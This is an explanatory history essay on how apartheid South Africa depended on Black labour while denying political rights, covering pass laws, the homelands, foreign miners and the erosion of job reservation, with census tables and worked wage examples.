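# The end of apartheid and the leverage of a majority whose labour the rulers needed

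## What was apartheid, and what did it need Black workers for?

Apartheid, an Afrikaans word for "apartness", was the system of racial law through which the National Party governed South Africa from 1948 until the early 1990s. Officials sorted every resident into one of four groups: White, Coloured (mostly people of mixed descent), Asian (in practice mostly Indian) and African, by far the largest. A person's group determined where they could live, which schools and hospitals they could use, what jobs they could hold and whether they could vote. Opposition movements used the word "Black" for all three groups outside the white one. The political scientist Elisabeth Wood explains in *Forging Democracy from Below* that they did this to reject the state's manipulation of identities. Below, "Black" has this wider meaning, and "African" refers only to the largest group.

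Apartheid law shut Black people out of politics, while the economy depended on them to dig the gold, work the farms, run the machines and clean the houses. White rule ended through negotiation in 1994, and historians still disagree about how much this dependence on Black labour contributed to its end.

### Votes, land and movement

South Africa became a single state in 1910, when two former British colonies and two defeated Boer republics joined in a Union. The Cape kept its property qualification, which let a significant minority of African and Coloured men vote. The other provinces never adopted it (Jeremy Seekings, *Who Holds Power in Post-Apartheid South Africa?*, 2007). Parliament took Africans off the Cape's common voters' roll in 1936 and Coloured voters in 1956, after which only whites chose the government.

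The government held that Africans had rights only in scattered reserves, the "homelands". These made up less than 12 per cent of the country, and officials planned to enlarge them to 13 per cent, according to the United Nations Unit on Apartheid's *This is Apartheid* (1970). About 39 per cent of Africans lived there. The rest lived in what the government called white areas, where most could not own property and none could settle in a town without an approved pass. Coloured and Indian people did not carry passes, but the Group Areas Act of 1950 let the government assign neighbourhoods to one race and remove everyone else. By February 1970 the responsible minister had reported removal orders against 68,897 Coloured families, 37,653 Indian families and 1,318 white families.

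Population in millions, with each group's share of the total:

| | 1951 | 1969–70 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 8.6 (68%) | 15.3 (71%) | 31.1 (77%) |
| White | 2.6 (21%) | 3.7 (17%) | 4.4 (11%) |
| Coloured | 1.1 (9%) | 2.0 (9%) | 3.6 (9%) |
| Asian | 0.4 (3%) | 0.6 (3%) | 1.0 (3%) |

The first and last columns are census counts. In the middle column, the African figure comes from the 1970 census and the other three from official estimates for mid-1969. The last column is for 1996 because no count between 1970 and the end of white rule covers the whole country. The censuses of the 1980s and 1991 left out the homelands that the government had by then declared independent.

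The figures for the African population are uncertain. The official estimate for mid-1969 was 13.3 million, but the census a year later counted 2 million more. Much of the gap came from earlier undercounting. The economist John Knight (1977) explains in *Labour Supply in the South African Economy* that before 1970, enumerators in the homelands had relied on gatherings of people and on what headmen told them. The corrections he adopts imply that the enumerators had missed about a tenth of all Africans. Even with these corrections, the white share of the population fell throughout the period.

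### The work

Gold paid for much of the rest of the economy, and in the first decades of the twentieth century it made up more than half of South Africa's exports by value. The ore was generally low-grade and lay deep, so each mine needed a great deal of capital before it produced anything. Governments fixed the price of gold, so mine owners could not raise it and relied on keeping wages low. Nicoli Nattrass and Jeremy Seekings (2010) conclude in *The Economy and Poverty in the Twentieth Century in South Africa* that investors would have stayed away if the mines had not been able to hold down the pay of unskilled Black workers. They cite a calculation by the economic historian Charles Feinstein that doubling African miners' wages would have cut dividends and taxes by almost two-thirds.

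That calculation treats white miners' pay as fixed. Between the world wars white miners earned about ten times as much as African miners, and Nattrass and Seekings point out that the mines could have paid Africans more if they had been able to pay whites less. Mine owners tried to cut white pay, but white miners responded with strikes and, in 1922, an armed revolt, and no government afterwards let the owners replace them freely. Cheap African labour therefore kept the mines profitable while allowing a white standard of living that politicians compared with Australia's and Britain's.

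The wage gap between white and African miners had not closed by the late 1960s. The Unit on Apartheid gives average monthly earnings in mining for 1968–69 as 297 rand for whites (a rand was then worth $1.40). Its sources give 18 to 23 rand for Africans, including food and lodging. *Privileged Race, Precarious Class* quotes a scene that shows how the work was divided. A white miner marks the rock face, a Black driller whom the company knows by a number bores a hundred holes in it, and the white miner then sets the charges. A supervisor concedes that the two jobs are not very different.

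For the other sectors the best single year is 1970, when census-takers recorded African and white workers by industry. The figures are in Knight, in thousands:

| | African workers | White workers | Africans as share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 605 | 63 | 91% |
| Manufacturing | 512 | 282 | 64% |
| Domestic service | 748 | 1 | over 99% |

The table leaves out Coloured and Indian workers, who were numerous in the factories. If they were counted, the African share of manufacturing workers would be below 64 per cent, and the share of all Black workers (African, Coloured and Indian) would be above it. Employers' returns show about 105,000 more Africans in manufacturing than the census does, a difference Knight attributes mainly to workers the census missed.

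The number of farm workers is less certain. The 1970 census gives between 1.0 and 1.2 million African workers in agriculture and forestry in the white areas, depending on the definition, while the agricultural census of 1969 gives 1.36 million, nearly half of them casual. Police officers conducted the agricultural census, and Knight suspects that farmers had reason to hide workers they employed illegally. Outside the western Cape, where Coloured workers did much of the work, the hired workers on white-owned farms were overwhelmingly African.

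Domestic service directly affected more white voters than any other kind of Black labour. In the late 1960s, just over half of white households in the nine main urban areas had servants, ranging from 28 per cent in Cape Town to 77 per cent in Durban. Farm workers and the census total for all other industries add up to something over 4 million Africans at work, not counting those farming in the homelands, in a country with fewer than 4 million whites of all ages.

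### The main actors

- The National Party, whose core voters were Afrikaners (Afrikaans-speaking whites, mainly of Dutch descent), held power without a break from 1948 to 1994.
- The African National Congress (ANC), founded in 1912, demanded equal political rights, and after the government banned it in 1960 it worked from exile and underground, with an armed wing called Umkhonto we Sizwe (MK).
- The South African Communist Party, illegal from 1950 to 1990, was the ANC's closest ally.
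- The United Democratic Front (UDF) joined hundreds of civic, student, church and labour groups inside the country from 1983.
- The Congress of South African Trade Unions (COSATU), formed in 1985, was the largest federation of mainly Black unions.
- The big mining houses, among them Anglo American and Gold Fields, raised the capital for the mines and acted together through the Chamber of Mines, which recruited workers across southern Africa and capped the average wage that a mine could pay Africans.

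### From 1948 to 1994

- 1948: the National Party wins a general election with a nearly all-white electorate.
- 1950: parliament passes the Population Registration Act and the Group Areas Act, and outlaws the Communist Party.
- 1960: police kill 69 people at a protest against the pass laws in Sharpeville, and the government bans the ANC.
- 1961: MK begins a campaign of sabotage.
- 1964: a court sentences Nelson Mandela and other ANC leaders to life in prison.
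- 1973: strikes over pay spread through Durban.
- 1976: police shoot schoolchildren in Soweto, and protest spreads to other townships, the segregated urban areas where Black families had to live.
- 1979: parliament amends the labour laws so that African workers can organise legally.
- 1983: the UDF forms to oppose a constitution that offers Coloured and Indian voters separate chambers of parliament and Africans nothing.
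- 1984: a revolt begins in the townships and lasts until mid-1986.
- 1985: the government suspends repayment of most of its foreign debt, and COSATU forms.
- 1986: the government declares a national state of emergency and detains tens of thousands of people, and the United States Congress imposes sanctions.
- 1989: F. W. de Klerk becomes president.
- 1990: De Klerk lifts the bans on the ANC and the Communist Party and releases Mandela.
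- 1993: negotiators agree on an interim constitution, with power-sharing for a transitional period.
- April 1994: the ANC wins 63 per cent of the vote in the first election open to all adults.

### Leverage

In this history, leverage means how much damage people can do to their rulers by withdrawing cooperation, given how hard it would be for the rulers to replace or coerce them. The difficulty of replacing or coercing them matters most.

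Suppose a factory employs 100 people, each of whom earns the owner 50 rand a week after pay and materials. They strike for 3 rand more a week each, which would cost the owner 300 rand a week, or 15,600 rand a year. If there are enough job-seekers at the gate to fill all 100 places within a week, he will sack the strikers, because replacing them costs him 5,000 rand once and he can keep paying the old wage.

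Suppose that 4 million workers stay at home nationwide, and that the queue holds 400,000 people able to do their jobs. Employers fill those places in the first week. The other 3.6 million stay empty for as long as the strike lasts, at a loss of 180 million rand a week, because nobody is left to hire. This is collective indispensability, where employers can replace any one worker, or any hundred, but not the whole workforce. The rulers may still send the police to drive people back to work. The strikers' leverage is therefore limited to the cost of replacing them or the cost of coercing them, whichever is cheaper.

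Real strikes fell somewhere between the two cases. In January 1973 workers at T.W. Beckett, a tea company in Durban, stopped work for higher pay. Managers gave them ten minutes to choose between working and dismissal, paid off about a hundred of them, and had armed police with dogs standing by. According to South African History Online, the company was then short of workers and had machines shut down. It took back 56 of the 91 people it had sacked, and on 24 January it announced a rise of 3 rand a week. At Motorvia in nearby Pinetown, drivers brought in from the Bloemfontein branch to replace strikers joined the strike instead. Neither workforce was close to indispensable to the country, but Beckett's was hard to replace because finding and training others took time, and Motorvia's because the replacements refused to work.

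These cases also show why being indispensable did not by itself give workers leverage. Enough of the four million had to stop work together, and each one who stopped lost wages and might also lose their job and, if African, the right to stay in town.

### The puzzle

White South Africa had long depended on African labour, and openly acknowledged it. The gold mines had needed it since before the Union, and the government's own *Official Year Book* for 1934–35, which Nattrass and Seekings quote, attributed much of the prosperity of trade and industry to "relatively cheap, unskilled non-European labour". Dependence on a disenfranchised majority was not enough by itself to end white rule, which lasted until 1994, or even to loosen racial exclusion, which tightened in the 1930s and again after 1948.

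Seekings writes that white rule appeared secure by the end of the 1960s. The government had defeated the ANC and silenced dissent at home, and the economy was growing fast and employing more Africans than ever. African trade unions had all but disappeared. Measured by the number of workers alone, dependence on African labour was at or near its height, but it brought those workers almost no political gains.

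The labour market makes the timing odder still. Nattrass and Seekings describe how South Africa went over the century from chronic labour shortages to nearly the highest measured unemployment in the world. Labour was scarce when white rule was safe and abundant when it ended, the opposite of what the simplest account of workers' power would lead us to expect. Writing in the 1970s, Knight could not tell from the statistics whether the country was running out of unskilled workers or building up a reserve of underemployed people, and he thought the prospects for reform depended on the answer.

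Employers who depend on workers can also have a reason to deny them rights, if they profit from the lack of those rights. Wood argues that South Africa's white elites resisted democracy for so long because their incomes rested on controls over labour that were unlikely to survive if everyone could vote. On her account, the need for Black labour helps to explain the repression as well as its end. That leaves the question of why a need that gave the rulers a reason to coerce for most of a century had, by 1990, given enough of them a reason to settle.

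## How did the state try to use African workers without making them citizens?

White employers wanted African workers in the towns, but most white voters did not want an African majority living there. In 1921 the Stallard Commission, an inquiry into local government in the Transvaal, proposed a rule meant to satisfy both groups. Africans would be allowed in a town only while whites wanted their labour, and should leave "when they cease to minister to the needs of the white man".

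Governments wrote this rule into law over the following decades, in a system of permits called influx control. *Pass Laws and the Disorganization and Reorganization of the African Population* (Savage, 1984) describes it as an attempt to keep Africans out of white areas for political security while letting in enough of them to supply cheap labour. By 1937 only 11 towns had used their powers under the system systematically, but the National Party extended it to the whole country after 1948.

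### One worker's path through the system

Tom Rikhoto was a contract worker on the East Rand, the industrial belt east of Johannesburg. Like every African over 16, he had to carry a reference book. The book held its holder's photograph and thumbprint, and officials stamped it with permits to live and work in town (Los Angeles Times, 1985). A 1952 law let any authorised officer demand the book "at any time", according to a 1970 press report, *Where's Your Pass?*.

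Having the book did not entitle him to be in town. Under Section 10 of the Urban Areas Act, as parliament amended it in 1952, an African could stay in a town for more than 72 hours only on one of these grounds:

- birth in the town and unbroken residence there since;
- 15 years of continuous legal residence, or ten years of work for one employer;
- being the wife or child of a man who qualified in one of those ways;
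- permission to work there, which came through a government labour bureau.

A man from a homeland had only the last of these. From 1964 he had to register with a labour bureau, whose officials could place him with an employer who had asked for workers. His contract lasted a year at most, and he had to go home to renew it. Regulations of 1968 imposed this annual return so that contract workers would never build up the ten years that gave a right to stay. He slept in a single-sex hostel, often a barracks with shared rooms, while his wife and children stayed behind. In 1964 the government had barred African women from entering towns without a short-term visitor's permit, and in the late 1960s it froze the building of family houses.

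An African worker who lost his job also lost his legal basis for being in town, and officials could stamp his pass book with an order to leave. In a 1967 circular, the government extended the principle to everyone who was not useful to an employer. It listed the old, the unfit, widows and women with dependent children as "non-productive Bantu" ("Bantu" was the official word for Africans) and told officials to settle them in the homelands.

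Rikhoto renewed his contracts with one employer for ten years and then claimed the right to stay. The East Rand Administration Board, which ran the controls in his area, refused. He took it to court, and in 1983 the country's highest court ruled for him. The ruling depended on the continuity of the work, so consecutive contracts could add up to ten years, as the Supreme Court of Appeal restated it in 1985. A union newspaper article of July 1983, *High Court Grants Contract Workers Permanent Rights*, reported that workers who qualified could now look for another job in town without going back to the labour office, live in the city permanently, and stay there if they became unemployed.

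Police enforced the rules with street checks and raids on homes. In interviews collected by Overcoming Apartheid, a Michigan State University archive, a Cape Town woman remembers raids at all hours, and a man says his pass was in order until an officer crumpled it and dragged him to the van. Savage counts 17.25 million prosecutions under the pass laws and related controls between 1916 and 1982, with a peak of 694,000 in 1967–68, or about 1,900 a day. The count comes mainly from police reports of cases, so it includes some people several times and leaves out everyone whom officials ordered out of town without a trial.

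### Citizenship somewhere else

The pass laws controlled where Africans lived, but Africans remained South Africans and could demand a vote. The government eventually responded by making them citizens of other countries. In 1951 Hendrik Verwoerd, the minister responsible for African affairs, denied any plan for independent African states. In 1959, as prime minister, he told parliament that the homelands could develop into full independence.

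The Bantu Homelands Citizenship Act of 1970 assigned every African to a homeland on the basis of language and descent, including people who had never been there. People at first kept their South African citizenship as well, but lost it when their assigned homeland accepted "independence", as Transkei did in 1976, Bophuthatswana in 1977, Venda in 1979 and Ciskei in 1981. No government outside South Africa recognised any of the four. Several million people became foreigners, and children born after independence could not acquire Section 10 rights. In August and September 1981 the authorities used a law for deporting foreigners to send 3,666 people from Cape Town to Transkei without a court hearing.

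The government also moved people into the homelands directly. Savage reports three estimates for removals of Africans:

- 668,000 labour tenants and squatters from white farms since 1960, or 1.3 million on another calculation, some of them because machines had replaced them;
- up to 993,000 people from urban townships that the government abolished between 1960 and 1972;
- 454,000 people from "black spots", African-owned farming land in white areas, between 1960 and 1979.

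If the categories do not overlap, they add up to between 2.1 and 2.7 million people. Historians commonly give a total of about 3.5 million for 1960 to 1983, which also includes the Coloured and Indian families whom the Group Areas Act displaced.

The effect on where Africans lived was large. The figures below are from Savage, who took the population shares from the demographer Charles Simkins's corrections to the census.

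| | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africans in towns outside the homelands | 25% | 30% | 28% | 27% |
| Africans in white farming areas | 35% | 31% | 25% | 21% |
| Africans in the homelands | 40% | 39% | 47% | 53% |
| Pass-law prosecutions a year (average of the five years to that date) | 227,000 | 380,000 | 622,000 | 299,000 |

The Unit on Apartheid's 1970 figure of 39 per cent was therefore already out of date. Prosecutions fell after 1970, but this did not mean that the government had relented. From 1972 it sent many of those arrested to "aid centres", where officials could release them or return them to a homeland, and it relied more on the shortage of houses to keep people out.

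### Did the homelands make labour cheap?

In 1972 Harold Wolpe, a South African activist who had escaped from detention and become an academic in Britain, published an influential explanation of why employers would want such a system. His article, reprinted in Beinart's *Segregation and Apartheid*, starts from the cost of maintaining a workforce. Wages have to cover the worker's food and shelter, but somebody must also raise the children who will replace him and look after him when he is sick or old.

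Suppose a miner needs 18 rand a month to support himself and 40 to support his whole family, himself included. If the family lives in town, his wages must cover all 40. If it lives in a reserve (the older name for a homeland), where its land, cattle and relatives provide the equivalent of 22 rand, the mine can pay 18 and the family still survives, so the reserve in effect subsidises the mine. This works only if the worker keeps going home, because his claim on the land and on his relatives depends on it. The Chamber of Mines made much the same argument to a wage commission in the 1940s, saying that the mines could pay less than industry only as long as men returned home after their contracts.

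Wolpe thought that the subsidy explained segregation before the Second World War and that its collapse explained apartheid. As the land wore out and the population grew, fewer families could feed themselves. Wages then had to rise unless the state held them down by force. On his reading, the National Party chose force, through a ban on African strikes, tighter pass controls and new factories on the homeland borders, where wage agreements did not apply.

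One objection is that the reserves were too poor to subsidise anyone, and Wolpe's own article contains much of the evidence for this. Before 1929, a Transkei family of five earned about £4 a year from selling produce, and families in the northern Transvaal were already buying grain to eat. In the Ciskei in the 1940s, nearly a third of families had no arable land. A 1966 survey found that in most reserves nearly one child in two died before turning five. Wolpe also conceded that there was hardly any data on how many migrants' families were farming in the early years, and inferred that most were.

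In the example above, if the land yields 6 rand instead of 22, the mine can still pay 18, and the family goes without the other 16. Employers could pay so little even without productive reserves, as long as the men had nowhere better to go, which the pass laws helped to ensure. Wolpe's account therefore seems better at explaining why employers defended migrant labour than how much the reserves contributed. It also fits the table, in which prosecutions rose while the reserves decayed.

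Historians also disagree about which employers benefited. Posel's *Influx control policy and the interests of manufacturing and commerce* treats what urban employers wanted in the 1950s as a central issue between the "liberals" and "revisionists" such as Wolpe, who saw apartheid as serving capitalism. The benefit is clearest for farmers, whose workers earned less than those in mines or factories. In 1969 farmers reported a shortage of 105,000 African men, and Knight argues that only the pass laws can explain why more farm workers had not left for the towns.

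### Miners from abroad

Another way to use workers without making them citizens was to hire them abroad, as the gold mines did. The Chamber of Mines recruited in Mozambique, Malawi, Lesotho and elsewhere, and sent the men home when their contracts ended. In the 1970 census, 352,000 of the 605,000 African mineworkers were foreigners.

The mines needed foreign African workers because South African men could often earn more elsewhere. Between 1958 and 1971 the gap between mining and factory wages widened, and the number of South Africans on the mines fell even though many people in the homelands did not have enough work. Knight suggests that many men preferred to wait at home for the chance of a factory job. In 1963 a government committee recommended replacing all foreign African workers within five years, but the government did not seriously try. Knight puts this down largely to the mines'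 weak finances before the gold price rose.

In the mid-1970s mine owners learned that a foreign government could cut off their labour. After a plane crash killed more than 70 Malawian miners in April 1974, Malawi's president, Hastings Banda, stopped recruitment and withdrew his country's men, who had numbered more than 100,000. Mozambique became independent in 1975 under a government hostile to apartheid, and within two years the number of Mozambican miners had fallen by more than half.

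By then the mines could afford an alternative because the gold price had risen, and they raised African wages steeply from 1971. Sugar growers in Natal, who recruited from the same districts, increased the basic pay of cane-cutters from 34 cents a day in 1969–70 to 1.75 rand in 1975–76 to stay ahead of the mines. The South African share of the African workforce on the gold mines rose from roughly a fifth in 1973 to more than half by the early 1980s.

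Foreign miners were harder to replace than unemployment in the homelands suggested. Knight calculated that in 1970 the rural homelands had 351,000 available men aged 20 to 39, the usual age for mining, if they took no rest between contracts, and 185,000 if each spent three months at home for every year away. Even with no rest, replacing the foreigners would have used up the whole pool. The mines' turn to local workers later gave the mineworkers' union a stronger bargaining position.

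### Why the controls failed

Influx control slowed the growth of the towns but never stopped it. On the corrected figures, the number of Africans living in towns outside the homelands rose from 3.4 million in 1960 to 5.6 million in 1980, though the share of Africans living there fell. Many were there illegally. In 1981 the responsible minister, Piet Koornhof, estimated that 85,000 of the 200,000 Africans in greater Cape Town were there illegally, a figure most observers thought too low.

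Poverty was the main reason people kept moving to the towns illegally. The more people the government pushed into the homelands, the less anyone could live on there. Eaton's *Rural Environmental Degradation and Urban Conflict in South Africa* traces the migration partly to the ruin of overcrowded land. A 1979 calculation in the *Financial Mail* shows how little prison could deter people. Someone from the Ciskei who worked illegally in Pietermaritzburg for nine months and then spent three months in jail would still raise his income for the year by about 700 per cent. Even with six months in jail, he would be far better off than if he had stayed at home. One worker quoted by Savage said that "the countryside is pushing you into the cities to survive".

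Many urban Africans had also stopped being migrants long before. Nelson Mandela wrote in 1955 about Rachel Musi, who had lived in Krugersdorp for 32 years with her husband, a municipal worker, and had seven children (Hirsch, *Season of hope*). No labour policy could plausibly treat such a family as visitors. Factory owners, unlike mine owners, had reasons to want workers who stayed and learned the job, and a government commission had recommended encouraging this as early as 1948. Some employers kept hiring people without papers despite the risk of a fine of up to 500 rand.

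Enforcement was also expensive, requiring police, courts, labour bureaux and administration boards. The state imposed a poll tax on Africans to offset the cost of governing them, but the tax never covered it.

After the Soweto revolt of 1976, the government asked its economic adviser, Piet Riekert, to review the system. His commission reported in 1979 and proposed dividing Africans more sharply into two groups. Those with Section 10 rights could move between towns if they had a job and approved housing. The 72-hour rule would end, but officials would check houses and workplaces and could send away anyone without a lawful job or lawful housing. When the government tried dropping the 72-hour rule in Pretoria in 1980, prosecutions there fell from 44,900 to 14,300 in a year. Local officials objected, and the experiment ended in 1981. In 1982 ministers proposed a bill to tighten controls, but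 referred it to a commission after heavy criticism.

### Why the government repealed the pass laws

In April 1985 the minister in charge admitted that the homelands had failed to stop Africans moving to the cities, according to the 1985 article *Influx Control and 'Urbanisation'*. That September an official committee recommended abolishing influx control. It rejected a partial reform because the housing shortage would have prolonged the old problems, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *S. Africa race policy dealt second blow*. Parliament passed the Abolition of Influx Control Act in 1986.

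On this evidence repeal looks like an admission of failure, but the controls had been failing for years, and as late as 1982 the government responded by proposing stricter ones. The controls also still had an effect. *Migration and urbanization in post-apartheid South Africa* treats their abolition as a natural experiment, because towns near the homelands should have received more newcomers than distant ones once people could move freely. That design makes sense only if the laws had still been holding many people back.

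Employers' need for more workers does not fit the date either. *At War with the Pass Laws* (Shear, 2013) describes how the government of Jan Smuts suspended enforcement in the major cities in 1942, when the wartime economy was booming and labour was in demand. But in 1986 unemployment was high, and employers could have filled most unskilled jobs from people already in town. The change since 1982 was political, with townships in revolt, foreign banks withdrawing credit and business leaders calling for reform.

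Most likely, workers and employers had made the controls too hard to enforce by ignoring them, and the crisis of the mid-1980s pushed the government to admit it. This was a kind of leverage, since millions of people had made themselves harder to coerce. But it came mostly from individuals looking for work rather than from strikes or negotiations, and it won them freedom of movement without political rights.

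Even that freedom had limits. The trespass laws stayed in force, as *New pass laws* pointed out in 1986, and Olivier's *The Abolition of Influx Control* recorded fears that officials would use them, along with squatting and slum laws, for the same purpose as the pass laws. According to the abstract of *South Africa's urban policy* (1988), repeal did not cover people from the "independent" homelands, and the state kept its controls on land and housing for Black people, against the wishes of business leaders. Many people subject to the pass laws already wanted more than their repeal. When the committee reported in 1985, a Black newspaper columnist told the Los Angeles Times that the goal was now political power, with which Black people could abolish the pass laws themselves.

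## Why did the bar on Black workers in skilled jobs break down?

The pass laws limited where Africans could work, and a second set of rules limited what work they could do. South Africans called these rules the colour bar or, where they had the force of law, job reservation. The rules kept skilled jobs, and the pay that went with them, mainly for whites. Most of these rules broke down before the pass laws did.

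### What held the bar in place

Mining had the oldest legal bar. Under the Mines and Works Act of 1911, officials wrote regulations that denied Africans the certificates needed for skilled work underground. An African miner could drill holes in the rock face but could not qualify to set the charges. A court struck down the regulations in 1923 because the act had not authorised discrimination by race. In 1926 parliament put the bar into the act itself, under a government that white workers had helped elect after the revolt of 1922.

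A 1951 law kept Africans out of skilled building work in white areas. Section 77 of the Industrial Conciliation Act of 1956 gave the Minister of Labour a much broader power to reserve any type of work for one race after an inquiry by a tribunal, but ministers used it in only a few trades. Estimates commonly put the share of jobs it covered at no more than about 3 per cent. In 1972 exemptions from section 77 let 4,686 Black workers into protected jobs. The minister told parliament that year that 290,000 Africans were doing semi-skilled and operators' work, so most of them had got those jobs some other way.

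Nkosi writes in *Bending the Colour Bar* that whites held the best jobs partly by tradition and partly by law. Much of the tradition consisted of agreements between employers and white unions. In steel and engineering, these agreements graded jobs and reserved the top grades for union members. Africans could not join a registered union, so the agreements excluded them without mentioning race. Apprenticeships also required several years of secondary school, which few African children received.

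The sociologist Owen Crankshaw separated the effect of schooling from that of the unions by comparing routine office jobs with skilled trades. For *African Advancement Under Apartheid* (Crankshaw, 1995), he reclassified about 600 occupations in the government's Manpower Surveys, which collected figures from employers every two years but left out farms and domestic servants. Africans held 15 per cent of routine office jobs in 1965 and 22 per cent in 1979, but their share of artisans was still about 2 per cent in the late 1970s. Because the two kinds of job required similar schooling, poor schooling cannot account for that difference. Unlike most white clerks and shop assistants, white artisans had unions strong enough to keep Africans out.

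### How the bar floated

Employers who could not hire African artisans could split the artisan's job and give the simpler part to African workers. Suppose ten white fitters earn 100 rand a week each and spend half their time on routine drilling. Their employer and union agree that five fitters will keep the difficult half at 130 rand a week, while the other five move to vacancies elsewhere that pay at least as well. Five African labourers who earned 15 rand a week become machine operators and do the drilling for 25 rand. The employer's wage bill for the work falls from 1,000 rand a week to 775, and every worker earns at least as much as before.

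Historians call this a "floating" colour bar because the line between white and African jobs rose, without disappearing, as whites moved up and Africans took over parts of their old jobs. In 1968 employers and unions in the steel and engineering industry sorted all manual jobs into eight grades. They opened 10,000 jobs in the lowest of the four protected grades to Africans in 1972, and 8,000 in the next grade a year later. By 1976 Africans could do some jobs in the two grades above that with special permission, and in 1978 the artisan grade opened to them.

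Workers in the metal industry, from the Manpower Surveys:

| | 1969 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| White artisans | 65,000 | 71,000 |
| African artisans | 0 | 3,000 |
| White semi-skilled workers | 15,000 | 6,000 |
| African semi-skilled workers | 29,000 | 189,000 |

The yearly totals fluctuate, probably because of survey errors, but the trend is clear. White artisans kept their trade, while African operators accounted for most of the growth in production.

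The government helped move the bar up to higher-skilled jobs. Ryklief (1996), in *The Manufacture of Chaos and Compromise*, describes how it trained white workers for better jobs so that Black workers could take the lesser skilled ones, and recruited white artisans abroad. On the state railways, a 1972 scheme gave each artisan up to four assistants to supervise. The government kept the building trade white partly by lowering the entry standard, so that white workers could become artisans in under two years, starting with a 15-week course.

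### The arithmetic of the shortage

The white share of the population nearly halved between 1951 and 1996. The number of white people still grew, but only by about 2 per cent a year up to 1969 and about 0.6 per cent a year after that.

If the economy grows by 5 per cent a year and output per worker by 2 per cent, it needs roughly 3 per cent more workers every year. Suppose there are initially a million skilled and supervisory jobs, all held by whites, and the number of white workers grows at the same rate as the white population.

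| | Jobs to fill | Unfilled if white workers grow 2% a year | Unfilled if they grow 0.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| After 10 years | 1,344,000 | 125,000 | 282,000 |
| After 20 years | 1,806,000 | 320,000 | 679,000 |

For a long time white South Africa could avoid this gap because many whites were poor or worked on the land. Nattrass and Seekings report that in mid-1933 perhaps one white male worker in twelve was on a public or subsidised works scheme. The share of Afrikaans-speaking white workers in farming fell from 30 per cent in 1946 to 8 per cent in 1970, and the share in white-collar jobs rose from 29 per cent in 1946 to 65 per cent in 1977. By the 1970s this reserve of white labour was nearly used up. Conscription also temporarily took young white men out of the workforce.

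Faster productivity growth would have shrunk the gap, but the economist Terence Moll calculated that South African growth not explained by extra labour and capital was only 0.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973. In South Korea and Taiwan it was about 3 per cent a year.

Officials denied that there was a shortage of white workers. In 1971 the Minister of Labour forecast that in 1973 the economy would need 1,112,200 white workers and have 1,134,850, a surplus of 22,650. His forecast assumed growth of 5.5 per cent and 14,450 immigrant workers a year. Without two years of those immigrants, there would be a shortage of about 6,000. The forecast also counted only the demand for white workers, so it presumably left out jobs that employers and unions had regraded for Africans. In Durban that year, a builders' association reported that about a third of the workers doing jobs reserved for whites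 were Black.

The shortage of skilled workers was never large enough to stop the economy. In 1990, after a decade of slow growth, employers still reported vacancies of 4 to 5 per cent for artisans in the electrical, metal and motor trades, according to Crankshaw. The shortage raised costs and slowed production, but employers could reduce it by splitting skilled jobs into simpler tasks. They had reason to want the bar lowered, but the shortage gave them no reason to want Africans to vote.

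### How job reservation ended

White South Africa had relaxed the bar before and then restored it. During the Second World War about 200,000 white men volunteered for service, and emergency rules let employers train Black workers for jobs that whites normally held. African employment in manufacturing grew by almost 8 per cent a year, and pay gaps narrowed. After the war the gaps widened again, and the National Party added new barriers. A labour shortage could therefore open skilled jobs while it lasted without changing who made the rules.

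In 1969 building employers asked the government to stop reserving bricklaying and plastering for whites, and it told them to find more white recruits first. The following year the Minister of Labour said that the survival of the whites mattered more than any temporary economic gain. But in 1971 the government let Coloured workers lay bricks legally in Johannesburg and Pretoria. In 1973, shortly after the Durban strikes, the Minister of Finance spoke of a great need to train African workers in white areas. White building unions protested, and one union's leader accused the government of selling out the white man.

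In the House of Assembly debate on the labour budget in May 1977, the opposition's labour spokesman, G. F. Jacobs, argued that job reservation did not even protect whites. He cited projections of about 21 million workers by the end of the century, at most one-seventh of them white. He said manufacturing needed four other workers to create one job for a white worker, so holding back Black employment also held back white employment. He added that whites were already leaving manual work.

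Parliament repealed section 77 in 1979 on the advice of the Wiehahn Commission, which also recommended legal rights for African unions. By then the section was easy to give up, because many of the jobs it protected had changed or no longer attracted white applicants. The bar lasted longest in mining. A 1974 scheme gave white artisans African assistants, with the agreement of the white Mineworkers' Union, but the law kept Africans out of the certificated jobs until the late 1980s. The mining bar rested on a statute as well as on agreements, and governments had been wary of provoking white miners since 1922.

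The end of legal job reservation helped raise the African share of artisans from 2 per cent in 1979 to 19 per cent in 1990. Even then, Africans remained concentrated in building, furniture and other trades with relatively few jobs or falling skill requirements. They were still only 6 per cent of artisans in the electrical trades, and they held 3 per cent of management posts.

### Did economic growth undermine apartheid?

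Liberal scholars thought that capitalism had weakened the colour bar. The economist W. H. Hutt held that competitive capitalism had steadily helped to break down colour bars, while government control of the economy had preserved them. Lingle, who quotes him, rejects both the ANC's view that capitalism produced apartheid and the National Party's claim to be capitalism's friend. Merle Lipton made the liberal case in more detail by examining employers' interests. Manufacturers needed skilled workers and customers, so apartheid cost them more as the economy developed, while farmers and mine owners had gained more from cheap unskilled labour. Anton Lowenberg used public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics, to explain apartheid as a policy that white workers and farmers obtained through their votes, at a cost to other whites.

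Radical scholars such as Harold Wolpe replied that apartheid had served capital and that growth would reproduce racial inequality in new forms. Martin Legassick described the floating bar as a way to adapt racial hierarchy to a changing economy. Stanley Trapido argued that Africans were taking over work once done by whites without any rise in pay. The evidence of the early 1970s supported the radicals, since it showed that the wage gap had widened during the 1960s. Lipton and the economist Jill Nattrass then found that the gap had narrowed in every sector between 1964 and 1974. Both findings could be right if most of the narrowing came after 1970.

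The two sides could also measure the same change differently. When the five labourers in the example above became operators, the ratio of the fitters' pay to theirs fell from 6.7 to 5.2, but the difference rose from 85 to 105 rand. A liberal could point to the lower ratio and a radical to the larger difference.

Timing is a problem for the liberal argument. The economy grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s, 3 per cent in the 1970s and 1.5 per cent in the 1980s. Pass-law prosecutions peaked in the 1960s, when the government had also crushed the ANC, and the government repealed job reservation and the pass laws in the slower decades that followed. Lipton and Jill Nattrass expected a recession to slow or even reverse the advance of African workers, but Africans entered the skilled trades fastest in the stagnant 1980s. Seekings suggests that growth created a demand for schooling and skilled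 workers whose political effects appeared only by the 1980s. This version of the argument fits the dates better, but it depends on those workers organising and making demands, which growth alone did not guarantee.

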